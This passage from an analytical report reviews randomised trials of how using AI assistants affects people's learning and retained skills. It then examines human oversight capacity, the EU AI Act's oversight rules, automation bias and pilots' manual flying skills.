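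A study with a much later test also found that using AI harmed retention. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 university students to study with ChatGPT or without AI and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the other group. A surprise test is a good measure of what people remember because nobody revises for it. But a single test after 45 days can't show whether the ChatGPT users learned less initially or forgot more afterwards.

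Some trials found that AI neither harmed nor helped learning. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment by Fan, Tang and colleagues in which 117 university students wrote essays with ChatGPT or with other kinds of support. ChatGPT improved the essays, but its users gained about as much knowledge as the others and applied it to something new about as well. With 117 people divided among several groups, the researchers could have missed a small or moderate difference.

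### Undergraduates tested a week later

Contractor and Reyes ran a trial and found that AI helped. They recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States for "a study on learning", without mentioning AI. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Everyone had the same introductory reading. Those allowed to use AI also had ChatGPT open in a browser tab, while the others had Google.

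Students then took a five-question test without AI and, about a week later, answered ten new questions. Those who had studied without AI got 56.3% right on the first test and 49.5% on the second. Those allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, or about a third of a question, and 5.1 points higher on the second, or about half a question.

Both differences are 0.27 standard deviations, because scores on the longer test varied less. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published *p*-values, is about 0.02 to 0.52 for the first test and nearly the same for the second. The true benefit could therefore be negligible or almost twice the estimate.

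These figures measure the effect of being allowed to use AI, and only about two-thirds of the students who were allowed to use it did so. If permission had no effect on the students who didn't use AI, then using AI changed scores on the first test by about 10 points (6.7 ÷ 0.67).

Cheating may have inflated the first result. About 5% of students without AI broke the rules on that test, according to observers or the students themselves, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain about 2.2 of the 6.7 points. The later test is better evidence because the AI group no longer had ChatGPT open on the same computer.

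The assignment also has a small weakness. In each of eight time slots, one of two computer labs was randomly chosen to allow AI, and students were randomly assigned to a lab. This makes the students in the two groups similar, but anything peculiar to one lab, such as a strict supervisor, affected everyone in it. This problem was worse in the calculator trials that assigned whole classes.

The essay results changed more between versions of the paper than the test results, which barely changed. In a draft from March 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported that graders preferred the essays students had written with AI. In the July version, which averages human and AI grades, that gain is small enough to be due to chance. The gain is clearer in the essays students wrote a week later without AI, which scored higher for style (0.30 standard deviations) and relevance (0.26). The overall grade for those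 essays rose by 0.20, which could also be due to chance.

Both groups spent almost the same time on the task, about 33 minutes, because students in a supervised lab had little else to do. The AI group spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that outside the lab many students use AI to finish sooner. A student who learns 10% more per minute but stops after half the time will probably learn less overall.

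### Cover letters a day later

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, also found a benefit, in three online experiments with several thousand adults. Participants first rewrote a bad cover letter as a pretest and had a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as using fewer words. In the first experiment, some of the 2,238 participants then practised on another letter with an AI tool that instantly rewrote it according to the principles, others practised on the same letter without AI, and the rest skipped practice. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter without AI.

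People who practised with AI typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, and finished slightly sooner, but they wrote better letters afterwards. The difference was 0.38 standard deviations, which puts the average AI user at about the 65th percentile of those who practised alone. When 87% of the participants came back for another test a day later, the difference was 0.41 standard deviations.

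The second experiment compared AI with more useful kinds of help. All 2,997 participants wrote a letter alone and revised it the next day. One group used the AI tool, another searched Google for examples and tips, and a third received comments and a rewritten letter from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. On a later unaided test, the AI group outscored the Google group by 0.46 standard deviations and the editors' group by 0.20.

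The AI tool beat experienced editors, but the scoring favoured it. The researchers had built the tool to apply the five principles, and another AI model scored each letter on how well it followed them. When other people read pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview, letters from the AI group and the editors' group did equally well. In the first experiment, these readers slightly preferred the AI group's letters, which won 54% of their comparisons, to those of people who had practised alone, which won 50%.

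The third experiment tested why the tool helped. Some of its 2,003 participants could only look at a letter that AI had rewritten, not edit it. They improved as much as people who had used the tool, and both groups did better than people who had practised alone. The benefit therefore came from seeing a good example, and working with the AI added nothing that the researchers could detect.

A 2026 trial with law students, led by Daniel Schwarcz, also showed no sign of harm. Students who used AI early on understood the material no worse when they later worked without it, and did better on the later work. Schwarcz discusses the trial in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* and warns that revising finished work with AI carries risks. He also argues that to use AI well, people need lawyers' habit of asking for counterarguments. If he is right, the result may not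 extend to people who haven't been trained to do this.

### Patent lawyers after three months

In most of these trials, people had access to AI for less than an hour. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, gave it to working patent lawyers for three months. A patent application has to describe an invention and define exactly what the patent protects, so a careless word can lose the owner some of that protection.

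The fullest account of the design is a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. The researchers randomly assigned 133 lawyers at 11 American firms to two groups: 90 received an AI writing tool and 43 kept using their usual software. Google made the tool, paid for the trial and was a client of the firms. Independent patent lawyers graded all the work without knowing who had used AI.

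Lawyers wrote better patent drafts with the AI tool. In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) reports an advantage of 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than those with more experience.

At the end of the three months, everyone had to correct a draft full of deliberate flaws without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than senior lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* also reports that juniors who had used AI had more strong scores and more weak ones than juniors who had not.

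Juniors had thus improved most while they had AI and least once it was gone. Autor told Fortune that young professionals should therefore beware of an "illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). Two of the other trials tested for such an illusion and did not find it. Middlebury students who were allowed AI scored better than the others but rated their knowledge no higher, and the people who practised cover letters with AI did not think they had learned more than those who practised alone.

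The difference between junior and senior lawyers is also much less certain than the headlines suggest. Only 91 lawyers took the unaided test, and 24 of them were juniors, 17 with AI and 7 without. With groups that small, the trial could easily miss a gain or a loss of 0.8 standard deviations. The estimate for the 67 seniors is more precise, but going by the group sizes alone, its 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 1.0. Statistical adjustments could narrow these ranges somewhat, but they probably would not establish that AI affects juniors and seniors differently, because that conclusion depends on the seven juniors without AI.

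The split in the juniors' scores comes from the same seven people. With a sample of seven, the true spread of scores could plausibly be anywhere from two-thirds of the estimate to more than twice as large.

Nearly a third of the lawyers never took the unaided test. The share was about the same in both groups, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people may have dropped out of each. An earlier unaided test would have helped to check this. Under the trial's registration, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, lawyers were to correct flawed drafts at the start and after three months, but they did so only after three months. The registration also allowed for up to 350 participants.

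### Why the results disagree

The main results differ in direction as well as size:

| Participants and task | What the comparison group did | When the unaided test took place | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| School pupils, maths with unrestricted GPT-4 | Practised without AI | After the practice period | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| School pupils, maths with hints | Practised without AI | After the practice period | Most of that loss removed |
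| University students, study with ChatGPT | Studied without AI | 45 days later | 11 percentage points lower |
| Undergraduates, an unfamiliar subject | Read, searched and wrote without AI | The same day and a week later | 0.27 higher both times |
| Adults, cover letters | Practised alone | The same day and a day later | 0.38 and 0.41 higher |
| Patent lawyers, correcting drafts | Worked with their usual software | After about three months of use | Seniors 0.45 higher, juniors no average gain |

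Each of these trials assigned people at random, which guards against confounders within a trial but not between trials. The Turkish and Middlebury trials differed in their students' age and ability, the subject, the type of test and the version of AI, so any of these could explain a difference in their results. Trials that varied one feature while keeping the rest the same give better evidence.

Whether a trial finds that AI harms or helps can depend on what the comparison group did. Suppose that practising with AI raises a pupil's score by five points compared with no practice. If the comparison group practises alone and gains eight points, the trial will find that AI lowers scores by three, but if that group gains only one, the trial will find that AI raises them by four.

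In the cover-letter experiments, people who practised alone did no better a day later than people who had skipped the practice, so the AI had almost no useful practice to replace. In the second experiment, the same AI tool had an advantage of 0.46 over a comparison group with Google, but only 0.20 over one with editors. People working alone did get useful practice in the fraction experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues.

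Riva and colleagues describe a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which 194 physics students had one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class built around active learning. The students learned more from the tutor, in less time. Active learning is a demanding alternative, so a poor comparison group can't explain every benefit of AI. But Kestin's team had designed the tutor for teaching, and they tested students immediately after each lesson.

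The type of help must matter as well as the comparison group, because unrestricted GPT-4 did more harm in Turkey than the version with hints, and the researchers compared both with the same group of pupils. But giving people the answer doesn't always harm learning, since people learned from the cover-letter tool even though it gave them a complete answer.

Lira and colleagues suggest that this is because a well-written letter shows the reader what good writing looks like, whereas the final answer to a maths problem often doesn't show how to reach it. Reading that 3/5 + 1/4 is 17/20, for example, teaches nothing about common denominators. On this view, what people learn depends on how much of the method they can see in the AI's output. The example-only group's results support this for letters, but nobody has yet run the matching experiment in maths, comparing people who see bare answers with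 people who see full solutions.

This explanation does not easily account for the developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Their assistant could write a whole program showing how to use the library, yet they learned less. They may have been working too fast to read the code closely. Code may also be harder to learn from than a one-page letter.

Restricting access to the AI doesn't always help either. In an exam trial that Contractor and Reyes summarise, students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students without one, and those with restricted access scored 0.13 higher. The 0.13 gain could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two AI groups, but the trial doesn't support the idea that less access means more learning.

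At Middlebury, students who mainly asked ChatGPT to explain things kept more of their gains than those who had it write for them. The type of help may explain this, but the students chose how to use ChatGPT, so existing differences between them could explain it instead.

A third possible cause is how closely the test matches what people did with the AI. In a single experiment, scores for following the five principles favoured the AI tool over the editors, but readers choosing whom to interview saw no difference, so the choice of measure clearly affected the result. Similarly, the Middlebury students with AI spent more time reading and then took a test of facts and concepts. A test of how quickly they could draft an essay might have favoured the students who had spent longer writing.

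A mismatch in subject between practice and test can't explain the harm in Turkey, however, because pupils there practised maths and took a maths exam. AI removed the steps from their practice that the exam required. A useful description of a trial would therefore include the steps people still did themselves, as well as the subject they studied.

Prior skill is the least supported explanation. Besides the patent lawyer result, Contractor and Reyes found that students in the lowest quarter for grades and entrance-test scores gained about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with up to 0.40 in higher quarters. Each quarter contained only about 53 students, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Lira and colleagues had thousands of participants and found no sign that the benefit depended on how well people wrote at the start. Prior skill may matter more in law or maths, where a beginner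 can't judge whether an answer is good, but these trials don't establish that.

Another possible explanation is the time AI saves. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues, which found that AI raised homework scores and lowered exam scores. Exam scores fell most among students who finished their homework unusually fast and did unusually well on it, presumably because AI had done it. The Middlebury students could not save time this way. But people who practised writing cover letters with AI spent less time practising and still learned more, so saving time does not always reduce learning.

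The delay before the test explains little of why some trials found gains and others found losses. The gains at Middlebury and in the cover-letter experiments were about as large later as on the first day, and losses appeared both soon after practice and 45 days later. Contractor and Reyes note that two other trials of retention found benefits. One was an earlier version of the cover-letter work, and neither was the 45-day trial.

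Contractor and Reyes also combined the estimates from 13 earlier randomised experiments with their own and found an average benefit of 0.18 standard deviations. As with the calculator meta-analyses, this average depends on which trials researchers have chosen to run. Many of the 13 tested an AI designed to teach. If more trials had tested chatbots that do the homework, the average would probably be lower, even though AI's effect in each setting would be the same.

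### Learning something new and keeping an old skill

Almost all of these trials measured how much people learned. The pupils were practising maths for an exam, the undergraduates were reading about a subject they hardly knew, and the adults writing cover letters were applying principles they had been taught minutes earlier. The Turkish pupils who used unrestricted GPT-4 may still have been better at maths after practising than before, so their 17% shortfall is evidence that they missed out on learning but can't establish that they lost skill.

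The benefits have the same limit. An AI-written example can teach someone to write a clearer letter today, but the same person might write worse after two years of sending whatever the tool produces. The people practising letters used the tool at most once before the test, and Lira and colleagues name repeated use as a question for future research.

The patent trial comes closest to testing an established skill, because its senior lawyers had practised for at least seven years. Three months of AI use did not make them noticeably worse at correcting drafts, and they may have improved. This is some evidence against rapid skill loss among experts. But the AI users probably kept practising this skill, since they had to check what the tool wrote. The flawed draft in the test also came from an AI, so they may have been more familiar with its typical mistakes.

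Writing a draft from scratch was the skill most at risk, because the tool took over that work. The lawyers who had the tool were allowed to use it on both drafting tests, so if they became better at correcting drafts but worse at writing them alone, the trial would have recorded only the improvement.

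## Why free choice of how to use AI brings selection back

Students at Middlebury were randomly assigned access to ChatGPT, but those who had it chose whether to open it and what to ask. Most trials of AI assistants leave these choices to participants. This makes the trials more like ordinary life, but it also means that people who use the AI in different ways may have differed from the start.

Suppose Dana and Tom join a trial with fraction problems, and both get a chatbot by coin toss. Dana dislikes fractions and asks for every answer. Tom enjoys them and never opens the chatbot. If Tom does better on the final test, the reason could be the extra practice he got or whatever made him want to practise. The coin toss can't separate these explanations, because it didn't determine who would ask for answers.

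### The effect of access and the effect of use

Such a trial directly measures the effect of access, which counts everyone who had the AI, including those who ignored it. The effect of use is the difference the AI makes to those who use it when they can. Estimating that effect by comparing users with non-users is observational, even within a randomised trial, because people chose for themselves whether to use the AI.

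The two approaches give very different answers in the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues. At the end, people in the AI group reported how they had mainly used the assistant:

| Group | People | Pretest problems solved | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI group, asked for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| AI group, asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
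| AI group, did not use the AI | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Controls | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

*The pretest figures come from subtracting each group's average change from its final score, so they may be off by a point.*

The 271 people who used the AI solved about 68% of the final problems, 21 percentage points less than the 37 who didn't. Using the AI probably doesn't explain that whole gap, because the non-users also scored 12 points higher than the controls, and neither of those groups had used AI. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so the people who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions or more determined.

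The randomised comparison gives a much smaller figure. The whole AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the controls solved 77%, so the effect of access was −6 points. About 88% of the AI group used the assistant. If access made no difference to the other 12%, the same division as in the Middlebury trial gives the effect of use:

−6 ÷ 0.88 ≈ −7 points

The same assumption makes it possible to explain the rest of the 21-point gap. Because people were assigned to groups at random, about 12% of the controls would also have ignored the AI if they had had it. Those people should have scored about 89%, like the non-users in the AI group. The controls averaged 77% overall, so the others must have averaged about 75%. People inclined to use AI therefore scored about 75% without it and 68% with it, which is the seven-point effect. The remaining 14 points are the difference between the 89% scored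 by people who ignore AI and the 75% scored by people inclined to use it but without access. That difference would exist even if nobody had AI. On these figures, selection accounts for two-thirds of the gap.

The seven-point estimate is also uncertain. Allowing for chance, the effect of use could be from about 1 to 14 points. It would be about five if the AI group's slightly lower pretest scores explain part of the difference in access.

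### When access matters by itself

Statisticians call the assumption behind this division, that access alone doesn't change non-users' scores, the exclusion restriction.

The experiment's instructions give some reason to doubt that people who ignored the AI worked as they would have in the control group. Liu and colleagues urged the controls to use pen and paper and take their time, but encouraged the AI group to use ChatGPT and warned them that it would be unavailable for some problems. People who ignored the AI might have worked less carefully as a result, or practised harder because of the warning.

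An effect of access on non-users alone would hardly change the result, because there were so few of them. If access lowered their scores by five points, the effect of use would be about −6 points instead of −7.

The instructions' own effect on scores would matter much more if it reached everyone. Suppose the advice about pen and paper raised all the controls' scores by three points. Then only three of the six points would come from using AI, and the effect of use would be 3 ÷ 0.88, or about 3.4 points. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving both groups the same advice about how to work.

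### Why similar pretest scores don't make the groups alike

The four groups did about equally well on the pretest, so Liu and colleagues concluded that people had started with similar skill and motivation. The pretest is too weak to support that conclusion.

The pretest had only three problems, each with one step, such as 1/2 ÷ 1/4. One of the final problems, (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4), took three steps. About half the participants solved all three pretest problems, so their scores could not distinguish those who could just manage a one-step problem from those who found fractions easy. The published averages and spreads imply that pretest and final scores correlated at only about 0.3 in the control group.

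The group of non-users was also small, at 37 people. They solved about 78% of the pretest problems, compared with about 75% for the people who used the AI, and the margin of error on that gap is about nine points either way. The true difference could therefore have been as large as 12 points in the non-users' favor, even on the easy problems, although the measured difference was not significant.

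Motivation is even harder to judge from three easy problems. Someone in a hurry might solve them, ask ChatGPT for the next 11 answers and then skip the hard problems at the end. In the data, that person would look the same as someone whom AI had discouraged. Liu and colleagues also compared people's scores with their own pretest scores. Scores fell by 11 points among those who asked for answers and rose by 11 among non-users. Impatience could still explain this, because it may only affect scores once the problems get hard.

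The trial can't separate the effect of asking for answers from the effect of asking for hints either, because it randomized only access to AI. If asking for hints did no harm, the 61% of people who asked for answers must account for the whole effect of access, and asking for answers did them about 10 points of harm (6 ÷ 0.61). If hints were just as harmful, each kind of use did about seven points of harm. Liu and colleagues warn that these subgroup findings are "not necessarily causal", but they conclude the same analysis by saying that the results show how relying on AI harms persistence and performance.

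### Six ways of using a coding assistant

Shen and Tamkin looked more closely at what people did with AI. They watched screen recordings of the developers who had learned Trio with an assistant, and sorted 24 of the 26 into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
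| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three patterns averaged about 33% and the other 12 about 69%. This 37-point gap is more than twice the difference between developers with and without AI. The table doesn't justify recommending the pattern with the highest score, in which people had AI write the code and then asked it questions. Only two people did that, and nobody knows what they would have scored if they had simply copied the code.

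The developers who kept asking AI to fix or check their code were the slowest and scored lowest. Relying on AI for debugging may have kept them from learning. But people who understand little also get more errors and have more reason to ask for help, so their difficulties with Trio may have led them to rely on AI. Similarly, a developer who asks why Trio works as it does may learn new libraries well with or without AI.

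The gap in quiz scores between the patterns is also suspiciously large. The standard deviation of the scores was about 21 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, ranking people by score and splitting them in half would produce a gap of about 33 points between the two halves' averages, slightly less than the gap between the patterns. Shen and Tamkin defined the patterns after watching these people, so the patterns probably fit them better than they would fit a new group.

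Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that the clusters are small. Anthropic first writes in its summary of the study that how people used AI "influenced how much information they retained", but later writes that the analysis does not draw a causal link between these patterns of use and learning.

### Players who think aloud

A larger study found similar differences between users, though access to AI had no clear effect overall. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people finish games of Othello, in which players try to end with the most discs on a 64-square board. One group of 111 people played the first game with an AI assistant that had access to the best next move, then played two games without it. They had to send the assistant at least five messages during the first game. Another 100 people played all three games without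 AI.

The people who had used AI finished the later games with 0.25 more discs on average (interval −0.58 to 1.09). But within the AI group, people who more often explained their own thinking to the assistant did better in the later games (correlation 0.36), and those who more often asked it for a move did worse (−0.22). During the assisted game, asking for moves had correlated with a better result (0.38).

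People who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages later finished with 1.78 more discs per game than the players without AI. Li and colleagues interpret this as a gain over playing alone, but they compared a selected part of the AI group with the whole solo group. The 100 solo players must also have included people who like to reason through a position, and those people may have beaten the solo average by just as much. Li and colleagues couldn't identify them because they had no assistant to talk to.

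Li and colleagues tried to rule out earlier skill as the explanation. Before the assistant appeared, they recorded whether each person's first move was the best one, how confident the person was in it, and how good they said they were at the game. The link with thinking aloud remained after adjusting for these measures. But the measures barely predicted later scores even among people who played without AI, so adjusting for them could not have removed much selection. Self-rated sense of direction had the same weakness in the GPS study. Li and colleagues accept this limitation and treat their results as associations.

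They also tested part of the explanation by rewriting real messages from players and sending them to the assistant again. Messages rewritten as direct requests for the next move got more direct answers, while those rewritten as questions about the previous move more often got a description of the position on the board. How people phrase a message therefore changes the help they get, but the test involved no learners, so it can't show whether phrasing changes what people learn.

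The fraction experiment by Maier and colleagues had the same combination of results. People with an ordinary assistant solved 62% of the final problems and people without AI solved 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But within the AI groups, people who asked for complete answers more often did much worse. Maier and colleagues also measured a likely confounder, how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Those who enjoyed it more asked for fewer complete answers and did better on the test, so this trait could explain some of the link even if asking for answers did no harm.

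### Assigning people a way of using AI

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning how people use AI as well as whether they have it. The Turkish maths trial did this by assigning some students a version of GPT-4 designed to give hints. Maier and colleagues instead left the tool unrestricted and randomly assigned prompts that encouraged people to use it in different ways.

Researchers randomly divided 704 adults in the UK into five groups. Everyone did 10 practice problems and then six new ones without AI. Four of the groups had an AI assistant during practice, which explained the method by default and gave the complete answer only to people who asked for it.

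Two of these groups received what Maier and colleagues call metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. After each practice problem, a short AI-written message described how the person had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. The message did not tell anyone to ask for less help.

Two groups, one of which also received the feedback, had a different incentive. They earned 10 points for a correct answer if they used no AI or asked only for guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

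| Group | People | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

With the groups combined, people who received feedback asked for complete answers on about 12% of the practice problems, compared with 16% or 17% for those who didn't. Their odds of asking were about half as high (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.22 to 1.00). They also scored higher unaided, about 66% compared with 60%, and their odds of solving a final problem were about 50% higher (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33).

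The experiment therefore measured unaided performance as well as offloading, but only minutes after practice, so we don't know whether the feedback would help people a week later. The improvement is also uncertain. Maier and colleagues count it as significant because they had planned one-tailed tests, but the usual two-tailed interval just includes no effect. People who received feedback scored about the same as people who had practised without AI, so the feedback did not make practising with AI better than ordinary practice.

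People were randomly assigned to receive the feedback or not, so selection can't explain the improvement. But the feedback may have done more than reduce requests for answers. On average, people who received it handed the assistant about half a problem fewer out of nine and solved about a third of a problem more on the final test. If fewer requests were the whole explanation, each extra problem people worked out themselves would have added about 0.7 of a correct answer. That is hard to believe, since people with only the assistant handed over 1.6 problems on average and solved just 0.2 fewer than people who had no AI. The feedback may also have made people study the solutions more carefully, or chance may have exaggerated its benefit.

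The results for points suggest that less AI use should not be a goal in itself. People offered points asked for help on 23% fewer problems than people with only the assistant, but they scored no better on the final test and may have scored worse. They made fewer requests for both answers and guidance, though the fall in guidance requests could be due to chance.

A similar trial could test whether thinking aloud helps Othello players. The assistant would reply to a randomly chosen half of the players only after they had typed a move and a reason for it. The researchers would then compare everyone in that half with everyone in the other half, including players who typed nonsense to get past the requirement.

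## What the evidence means for human oversight of AI

Most of the trials tested whether people could do a task after losing access to AI. Overseeing AI depends instead on oversight capacity, the ability to notice when an AI system errs, judge the error and act on it. Someone might lose the ability to do a task but still spot mistakes in it, or the reverse.

Suppose Dana oversees an AI system that pays her employer's suppliers, and it pays the same invoice twice. To stop the error, she has to be paying attention, notice the second payment, judge whether it is a mistake or a repeat order, and get it cancelled. If she manages each step 90% of the time, provided she has managed the one before, she will stop about 66% of such errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If her success rate at noticing drops to 70% and the others stay at 90%, she will stop about 51%. She also has to be able to process invoices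 herself if the system goes offline.

Studies of AI reliance have mostly measured the last step of oversight, working without the system. Liu and colleagues counted how many problems people solved and skipped after losing access to ChatGPT, but did not test whether they could spot its wrong answers. The colonoscopy studies measured whether doctors paid attention and noticed growths, but not whether they noticed the software's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind on debugging questions, which are closer to a test of oversight because anyone who checks AI-written code has to find and explain errors in it. The patent trial came closest, because lawyers had to correct flaws in a draft that AI had written. Gerlich's survey asked people to describe themselves, so it measured none of the steps.

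### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

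These requirements cover attending, noticing, judging and intervening. Article 14 does not require overseers to be able to do the work themselves after they stop the system.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

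Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify how to maintain that competence once AI does the routine work. The Act's general duty on AI literacy won't solve this problem. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

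Article 14 also requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when available evidence shows it to be wrong. Awareness may not be enough, because a 2010 review cited by Gan and Gan found that the bias affects experts too and that training and instructions had not prevented it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it.

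Automation bias can occur without any loss of skill. Suppose Tom catches 60% of errors when he checks documents alone, but only 40% when an AI has marked the documents as correct. If he returns to 60% as soon as the AI's marks are removed, he was deferring to the AI and has kept his skill. Practice without AI would do little for him, but hiding the AI's verdict until he has recorded his own might help.

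### One gap, three possible futures

If an organisation is about to give everyone AI, it matters a lot whether relying on AI lowers people's ability or is merely a sign of low ability. For example, a company might have 100 reviewers who check AI-written reports. Half rely heavily on AI in their daily work and catch 45% of errors in a test without it. The other half rely on it little and catch 60%, so the average is 52.5%.

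If selection explains the whole gap, the heavy users were weaker to begin with. The average catch rate would stay at 52.5% whether the company banned AI or made everyone rely on it heavily. The company could raise the average by choosing better reviewers, since the stronger half would catch 60% however much they used AI.

If reliance causes the whole gap, all reviewers would catch only 45% of errors once they all relied heavily on AI. Out of 1,000 errors, they would miss 550 instead of 475. Choosing light users as reviewers would help only as long as they remained light users.

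A mixture is also possible. In the second fraction experiment, selection accounted for roughly two-thirds of the gap between people who used AI and people who ignored it. If the same proportion applied here, ten of the 15 points would come from selection and five from reliance:

| Explanation of the gap | Everyone relies heavily | Everyone relies little | Only the current light users review, and still rely little |
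|---|---|---|---|
| All selection | 52.5% | 52.5% | 60% |
| Two-thirds selection | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| All caused by reliance | 45% | 60% | 60% |

*Share of errors caught without AI. The middle column assumes that heavy users recover whatever reliance cost them.*

The last column is the same in every row, so the company can't tell which explanation is right from the success of choosing light users. To find out, it would have to change how much people rely on AI, preferably at random, and test them again.

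Missed learning would produce a slower decline. Suppose reliance does no harm to experienced reviewers, and all 100 initially catch 60% of errors. Ten leave each year, and their replacements, who learned the job with AI, catch only 45%. The average falls to 52.5% after five years and 45% after ten, although no individual has got worse. Retesting the same people every year would not reveal this decline. The company would need to compare new reviewers with earlier recruits at the same stage of their careers, because beginners may be weaker than experienced staff anyway.

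### Pilots who monitor automation

Airline pilots are the closest precedent for human oversight of AI because they have spent decades supervising machines that do much of their former work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 volunteers who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

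In a simulator, the researchers took away different parts of the automation. The pilots mostly kept the aircraft on its assigned course, height and speed by hand, but they had more trouble navigating without the computer. Almost all could still operate the older radio equipment, but seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

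The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their assigned height |
| Pilot's heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
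| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling |

Pilots therefore had more difficulty judging the problem and acting in time than noticing it. With the faulty altimeter, all five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their height, but so did seven of the 11 who checked. These pilots would have scored nearly full marks on an oversight test that recorded only whether people noticed a problem. They may also have been more alert than usual, since people in a simulator study can expect something to go wrong.

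All 16 pilots reported considerable early training in radio navigation, and none had practised it recently, so they more likely lost the skill than never learned it. But the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study that did have a baseline. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills declined significantly. This is good evidence of decline through disuse, although those pilots had stopped flying altogether rather than switching to supervising a machine.

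Casner's pilots tended to make more navigation errors if they thought more often about things unrelated to the flight (correlation 0.56, 95% interval about 0.09 to 0.83). The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the skills it replaces. But they measured mind-wandering and errors in the same session, so inattention that day could also explain the link.

### How pilots came to have less practice

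The pilots who volunteered for Casner's study had some choice over how much they practised. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, and only two also switched off the display that shows how to steer. Confident pilots may practise more and may also be more willing to volunteer for a test.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) avoided most of the bias that comes from relying on volunteers by choosing pilots at random from one European airline, which scheduled the test as part of their work. The study compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. All the pilots had to fly an approach by hand after the autopilot failed.

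Seven of the captains (25.9%) and two of the first officers (6.7%) strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's licence. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. The difference was much clearer in their typical deviations from the ideal path, which were more than twice as large for the captains.

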